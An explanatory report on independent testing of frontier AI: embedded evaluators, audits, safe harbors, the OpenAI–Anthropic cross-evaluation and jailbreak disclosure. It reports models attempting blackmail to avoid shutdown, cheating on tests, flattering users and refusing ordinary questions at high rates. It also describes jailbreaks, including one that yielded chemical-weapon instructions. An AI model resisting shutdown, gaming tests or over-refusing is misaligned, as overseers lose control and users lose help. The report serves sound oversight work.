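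In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the partners credible and the work valuable, but says the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part resembles contract work. That seems right, because Goodfire's main purpose in the programme is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, and the public benefits only from what Goodfire publishes.

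Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, similarly complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks conversations with staff matter because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing.

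OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Even with deep access, an assessor may see a great deal about one training run and nothing about the rest of the company. It can then check the question OpenAI agreed to, but is unlikely to find a problem nobody thought to include.

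The publication terms are more detailed than those METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes such rights to explain the conditions of Apollo's work as essential to the agreement.

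These terms protect OpenAI from an employee's mistake or exaggeration, but they may discourage employees from coming forward. NPR reports that if someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to raise a concern about OpenAI probably wouldn't want the company told first.

Transluce will be unable to publish results about at least one of the models it examines. It may examine a model that exists only inside OpenAI, but can publish results only about released ones. For the public, r is therefore zero for internal models, although risks at that stage were a main reason for embedding evaluators. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people outside OpenAI's management will see them. Transluce will also publish which access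 requests OpenAI turned down.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, lists this among seven principles the company published in September. A delay is sensible when a finding would help an attacker, but it means that hearing no bad news in the first weeks after a test is very weak evidence of safety.

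### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details but said its work required a high degree of trust. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive material, even when someone shares it with a safety organisation and means well.

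The three researchers denied mishandling anything. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can be monitored, and the researchers' open letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

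Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Korbak could be right that speaking to METR was part of his job and still have shared something he should not have. OpenAI may also have applied an unclear rule harshly.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. In the letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the researchers wrote that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". The researchers aren't neutral, but their claim is plausible. An employee who sees colleagues lose their jobs after contact with an evaluator, without knowing exactly what they did wrong, has good reason to say less. OpenAI's November rules may help by clarifying whom employees can talk to and how, though they do this partly by allowing fewer conversations.

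### Legal protection for open testers

People who attack a public model uninvited need no contract with the company, but they also lack the protection a contract can give. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a company can close a tester's account or threaten legal action. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts.

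Under a 2022 US Justice Department policy, federal prosecutors should not bring charges under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also covers only security research, which may not include getting a chatbot to produce dangerous medical advice. Entrants in a bounty have clearer permission, but they must follow the company's rules about what to attack and how to report what they find.

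Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to create targeted "safe harbors" that legally protect safety research and auditing done in good faith. The protection would apply only to people who follow established good practice, so that it did not excuse real harm. Professional auditors could meet that condition more easily than a lone hacker like Pliny, who publishes a bypass within days of a model's release. But lone attackers sometimes find what professionals miss, so protecting only accredited people would remove some of the variety that makes open testing useful.

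### The case for formal audits

All the arrangements so far depend on separate agreements that companies made voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues propose replacing them with regular audits, in which independent experts would get secure access to non-public information, check a company's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with relevant standards.

They argue that openness alone can't give people good reason to trust AI companies. Many important details are confidential for good reasons, and most readers couldn't interpret them anyway. Other industries solve this by letting auditors see private records and publish conclusions that others can rely on. An audit would also cover the whole company, including internal use of models, protection against theft and how managers make safety decisions. METR's four-company exercise came closer to such an audit than any test of a single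 model.

The proposal has four assurance levels, which differ in how much auditors have to take on trust. At the first level, which matches current best practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more private information and examine the company more broadly. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

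These levels are separate from the access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed for testing models. An evaluator could have full white-box access to a model and still not know whether the company's staff respond to alarms.

Audits would also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with its assumptions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. A finding about Fable 5's launch classifier, for example, would have lapsed within a month.

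The most immediate objection to full audits is the amount of skilled labor they require. METR's November assessment took about 27 person-weeks to answer essentially one question about one company. Fully auditing several developers, and repeating the audits after major changes, would need many more specialists than the field has now. If auditors hired quickly, audits might become the box-ticking exercise that Brundage and colleagues warn against. Their proposals include accrediting auditors and requiring audits of the AI systems that governments buy. That requirement would give companies a commercial reason to pay for audits. Large developers could afford them more easily than small ones, which is an argument for concentrating on the most advanced models.

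Security is also a reasonable objection, since every auditor with access could leak information. The audit proposal would let a few members of a team read the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality agreements, or have an AI system summarise data that auditors may not see directly. Banks and software companies already share secrets with auditors and security testers, so the problem is manageable in principle. But a summary is only as reliable as the system that writes it, and the auditors would have no independent way to check what it left out.

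The hardest objection to answer is capture, meaning that auditors come to serve the companies they audit. Companies that choose and pay their auditors can favour lenient ones. Friendships and the prospect of a job can make even unpaid auditors lenient, which is one reason Gyges rejects the comparison between METR and a bank supervisor. A supervisor has legal authority over the bank, whereas METR works at Anthropic with Anthropic's permission.

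Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for anyone who moves between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose standard contract terms, to make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor, and a nonprofit body, with government-approved standards, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work and influence from such a system but would also be constrained by these rules.

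None of this gives auditors a right of access unless a law or a major customer demands an audit. Public money could also reduce the dependence on companies. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Anthropic would be helping to design its own inspection, which is unusual for a company, so people who don't work for it will need to examine the details.

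## Ways to settle disagreements between testers

Auditors with full access could still disagree with a company or with each other. The disputes in these cases are about five questions: whether an event occurred, what counts as success, how serious the result is, what caused it, and whether a fix works. Many involve more than one. Anthropic, for example, questioned both whether Fable 5 had written the answers in Pliny's screenshots and whether such answers counted as a jailbreak. Proof that Fable 5 wrote them would not have shown that they were dangerous.

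| Question in dispute | Method | Case | Where the method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | Reproduction on the same checkpoint | Pliny's screenshots of Fable 5 | Outsiders can't get the same version or can't tell which model answered |
| Did it happen? | Published replies and revisions | Anthropic's staff survey, which METR corrected | The company may not reply, or readers may see only the corrected text |
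| What counts as success? | Definitions fixed in advance | "Universal" jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Testers get a result the definition did not foresee |
| What counts as success? | Several scorings published together | Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | The scores are too far apart to support a conclusion |
| What counts as success? | Judge panels | The Italian institute's attacks on Fable 5 | The judges share a bias or never see the answers in question |
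| How serious is it? | Comparison with weaker models | Amazon's report on Fable 5 | Testers try only easy tasks |
| How serious is it? | A shared severity scale | Amazon's report on Fable 5 | The company scores its own flaw |
| What caused it? | A reader with no stake | Mythos 5's attack on real people | The records fit more than one explanation |
| Does the fix work? | A retest by whoever found the flaw | AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 | The tester gets the wrong version, or a new attack works |

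### Reproducing a result

The Frontier Model Forum notes that reproducing a result may require a nearly identical model version and complete documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules. Models also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so a few failed attempts are weak evidence that the original result was wrong. If an attack works one time in ten, a tester who tries it ten times has a 35% chance of seeing it fail every time, and would need 29 tries to bring that chance below 5%.

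With Fable 5, testers could not always be sure which model they were testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate it because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. Two testers could therefore publish scores for "Fable 5" that came from different mixtures of the two models. Recording which model gave each answer would remove much of this confusion.

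### Agreeing on the test beforehand

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state which claim a test is meant to support. To find out the most a model can do, they should give it the best tools and software a capable user would have, but to compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. Both results can be correct when a model looks weak in a standard set-up and strong in one designed for it.

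The token budget alone can make a large difference to a test result. When AISI raised a model's budget in a simulated network attack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported much lower performance. OpenAI says such a score should count as performance at that budget, not as the model's limit.

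The set-up for a test of safeguards should match the attacker the company claims to resist. AISI wrote its own software to strengthen its jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI accepts that a simpler test could have missed how severe the attack was. OpenAI also says that testers with too large a budget could exaggerate a problem. This concern is reasonable, but a company could use it to dismiss almost any successful attack unless both sides agreed on the attacker's budget before the test.

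OpenAI's recommendations do not cover claims about how a model tends to behave, which OpenAI says need more work. AISI and Anthropic disagreed about a claim of this kind when they disputed why the successors to Mythos 5 behaved better.

### Finding a neutral reader

A reader with no stake in the outcome can check whether a company's explanation fits the records. METR, for example, has published a brief investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the Hugging Face incident. But when the records fit two explanations equally well, as they do for the better behaviour of Mythos 5's successors, only an experiment can tell the explanations apart.

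A reader who depends on the company may also be lenient. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a proposed rule under which "auditees can pay but not select" their auditor, though someone else would then have to choose the auditor.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. They published their results in August. Both companies had expertise that outside evaluators often lack, but each was judging a competitor.

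OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models were among the best at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks. The two companies' models performed almost the same in 13 scenarios, each run 100 times, that tempted a model to deceive or break a promise.

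The models differed most clearly in how they handled factual questions without web access. Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of them. OpenAI's models nearly always answered the questions in one of the two sets, and got more right but also many more wrong. On that set, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

Testers can disagree because they define success differently, and running the test again would not settle that disagreement. Suppose two models are each right half the time when they answer. One answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while the other answers 90 and gets 45 right and 45 wrong. A tester who counts errors will prefer the first, more cautious model, and one who counts correct answers will prefer the second.

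*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* summarises Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic used Claude-based agents to hold thousands of simulated conversations with each model, and placed the models in hand-written scenarios where they could do harm. Another automated investigator ran 50 open-ended audits of each model. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than the Claude models to help with simulated misuse, such as planning terrorist attacks. All the models sometimes flattered users, and all would attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down when given a strong incentive and a clear opportunity.

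In Anthropic's tests, o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, at about 4% in extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Each company found that a rival's model refused too often. The findings are compatible because OpenAI counted unanswered trivia questions, while Anthropic counted refusals in unusual simulated situations. But a reader who saw only one report could easily misjudge which company's models were more cautious.

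Both companies warned against comparing their models directly. OpenAI knew its own models better and had barely adapted its tests for Claude. It had developed many of the difficult prompts and nearly all the deception scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own models, which could make those models look worse. It also left out a type of instruction that Claude does not support, even though adding it improved the scores of o3 and GPT-4.1 on one test.

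Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the results, which could have introduced bias. Most of its tests used a text format that did not follow OpenAI's recommendations and may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests depended on writing the start of a model's answer, which OpenAI's public interface did not allow.

OpenAI found that its automated grader was often wrong. When a landlord asked how to hide discrimination against tenants, Claude Opus 4 listed only lawful criteria, but the grader marked this as a successful jailbreak. After reading many such cases, OpenAI concluded that grading errors caused most of the gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on one jailbreak test. This correction favoured a competitor, so it is more believable than one that improved OpenAI's own scores.

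The exchange was good at finding faults in the tests, but it was not designed to settle a dispute. The companies did not agree beforehand on what result would support which claim, and no neutral party ran the tests or scored the answers. OpenAI also released GPT-5 before the results came out, so the results described models it was already replacing. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* quotes Anthropic's researchers as calling the science of alignment evaluations "new and far from mature".

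### Adversarial collaboration

Psychologists have a method in which opponents design the deciding test together. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, call it adversarial collaboration and suggest eight rules:

1. Before criticising an opponent's work in print, consider proposing joint research. If the differences are deep, ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter.
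2. Design the first study together. Each side says what results would change its mind and how it would interpret unwelcome ones, and the arbiter writes this down.
3. If the sides disagree about unpublished data, repeat that experiment as part of the first study.
4. Expect the first study to be inconclusive, and let each side propose one more.
5. Publish a joint article, with separate discussions of an agreed length if the sides still disagree.
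6. Give the arbiter control of the data, and the freedom to publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
7. Work quickly, to deadlines agreed in advance.
8. Give the arbiter the casting vote on where to publish.

Their own dispute concerned a well-known puzzle about Linda, an outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Kahneman thought people made this mistake because Linda resembles their image of a feminist.

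Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about a version in which people estimate how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. Hertwig suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as meaning both groups added together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". If so, a clearer phrase, "bank tellers and are feminists", should remove the effect. Kahneman predicted the effect would remain. Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data by having separate groups of students judge each description.

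| Average estimate out of 100 women like Linda | First study: one other category to judge | Second study (Hertwig's): no other category | Third study (Kahneman's): five others, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The first study supported Kahneman, because the clearer phrase made no difference. Hertwig then proposed removing the other category, and the effect disappeared for the clearer phrase, which surprised Kahneman. When Kahneman's follow-up added more categories, the effect returned. Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one of several causes, and Kahneman conceded that people can avoid the mistake in some conditions. Neither had predicted that the extra categories would matter, and they still disagreed about why they did.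 Other researchers later repeated the study with 1,032 people. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* reports that the results for Linda supported Kahneman's original explanation.

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration but thought the results were better. They rarely gave up their theories, though many came to understand the problem better. Everyone who responded had finished or nearly finished a project, so the survey probably makes the method look more successful than it is.

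The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for near-term events that would change their minds about the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover dangerous abilities in AI, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to one of their top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups' estimates.

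That project compared forecasts about the distant future, which no experiment can settle now. Testers' disputes are usually narrower and better suited to the method. For example, AISI and Anthropic could design an experiment together to find out why Mythos 5's successors behaved better, and write down beforehand the attack rates they would expect under each explanation. An arbiter such as METR would hold the results.

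Anthropic would probably find the sixth rule the hardest to accept. An arbiter who can publish without the company's consent has more freedom than Anthropic or OpenAI has usually given evaluators who see confidential material. Speed would also be a problem. According to *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, each project in a large programme that uses this method to compare theories of consciousness takes years and a lot of money. An AI company may release several models in that time.

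### Reporting jailbreaks like software flaws

Software companies have long had a routine for handling flaws that outsiders discover. For example, under its *Global Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security company NCC Group investigates a flaw, notifies the vendor, deals with the risk to its own clients and then publishes a technical advisory, though it can disclose faster in exceptional circumstances. The vendor has time to fix the flaw before publication, and a reason to do so because it knows the flaw will become public.

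In September 2025, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on adapting this routine to AI safeguards. Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, reports that they started from the NCSC's existing guidance on software flaws and AISI's experience of judging the Gray Swan contest. Their advice covers both bounties and programmes for reporting bypasses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they recommended that developers:

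- define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success
- review the safeguards themselves and deal with the weaknesses they find before inviting outsiders
- make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with a unique identifier for each.

These measures should prevent many arguments about whether a bypass occurred and whether it counts. AISI and the NCSC left the harder questions open, including how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, how to fix a weakness, and how to handle an attack that works on several companies' models. They also warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that having a programme does not by itself make a model safer.

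Jailbreaks differ from software flaws mainly in how they can be fixed. A programmer can often find the faulty lines of code and correct them. A jailbreak exploits something the model or its classifiers learned, so a repair may block the reported prompt but miss a variation of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Google considers such problems unsuited to disclosure programmes because they need long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's retraining of its classifiers in 2025 supports their view, but AISI kept finding new jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 after each repair. A company can't make even a temporary repair until somebody reports the flaw.

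Publishing a jailbreak is also riskier than publishing an ordinary software flaw, because the same technique may still work on other companies' models after one company has fixed its own. *Policy Pulse* (2026) therefore calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". With an open-weight model, nobody can repair all the copies. A researcher may have to withhold the details for much longer, or publish only a general description.

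Companies have often responded with strict confidentiality. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons require researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed, and neither company's agreement clearly allows a researcher to warn other companies. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is unpaid but much more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

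Other companies may offer no suitable channel. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This was one email, and the company may handle other reports differently. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, and says that even with good contacts he has seen companies dispute the severity of a finding and set their own timetable for fixing it.

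Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak by a common standard, tell all affected companies and relevant government bodies at once, give the companies a set period to make repairs before publication, and publish how long each one took. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, but the tool still depends on companies choosing to take part. Because a clearing house would hold a collection of working jailbreaks, it would be an attractive target for thieves.

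### Who decides when a dispute stays open

The company usually settles disagreements itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let a researcher appeal to an independent expert about the severity of a jailbreak. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would damage its reputation by doing so too often, because published statistics would show how often it happened.

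A government can stop a release before any harm occurs, as the United States did with Fable 5. That is a strong reason to give it the final say on the most dangerous models, because a disaster would also harm people outside the company. But officials can be wrong, so a fair procedure would at least give the company the technical evidence and let it appeal.

A court could hear such an appeal, order both sides to produce documents and question their experts under oath. It would be better at deciding whether the government had the legal power to restrict a model than at measuring how dangerous a jailbreak was. It might also be too slow, since the dispute over Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks.

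Courts can also decide whether a company is liable for harm. The prospect of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to take warnings seriously, but it may also discourage them from keeping records. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a documented risk could help someone prove negligence. A company might therefore prefer not to acknowledge a report. A law requiring companies to record and answer serious reports would reduce that temptation.

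The public has the least formal power, although customers can refuse to use a model and voters can demand stricter laws. People can judge a dispute better when they can check the claims themselves. Anyone with enough money and skill can test OpenAI's claims about gpt-oss-120b, but most people can't read Amazon's report on Fable 5 or the government's evaluation, so they have to decide whom to believe.
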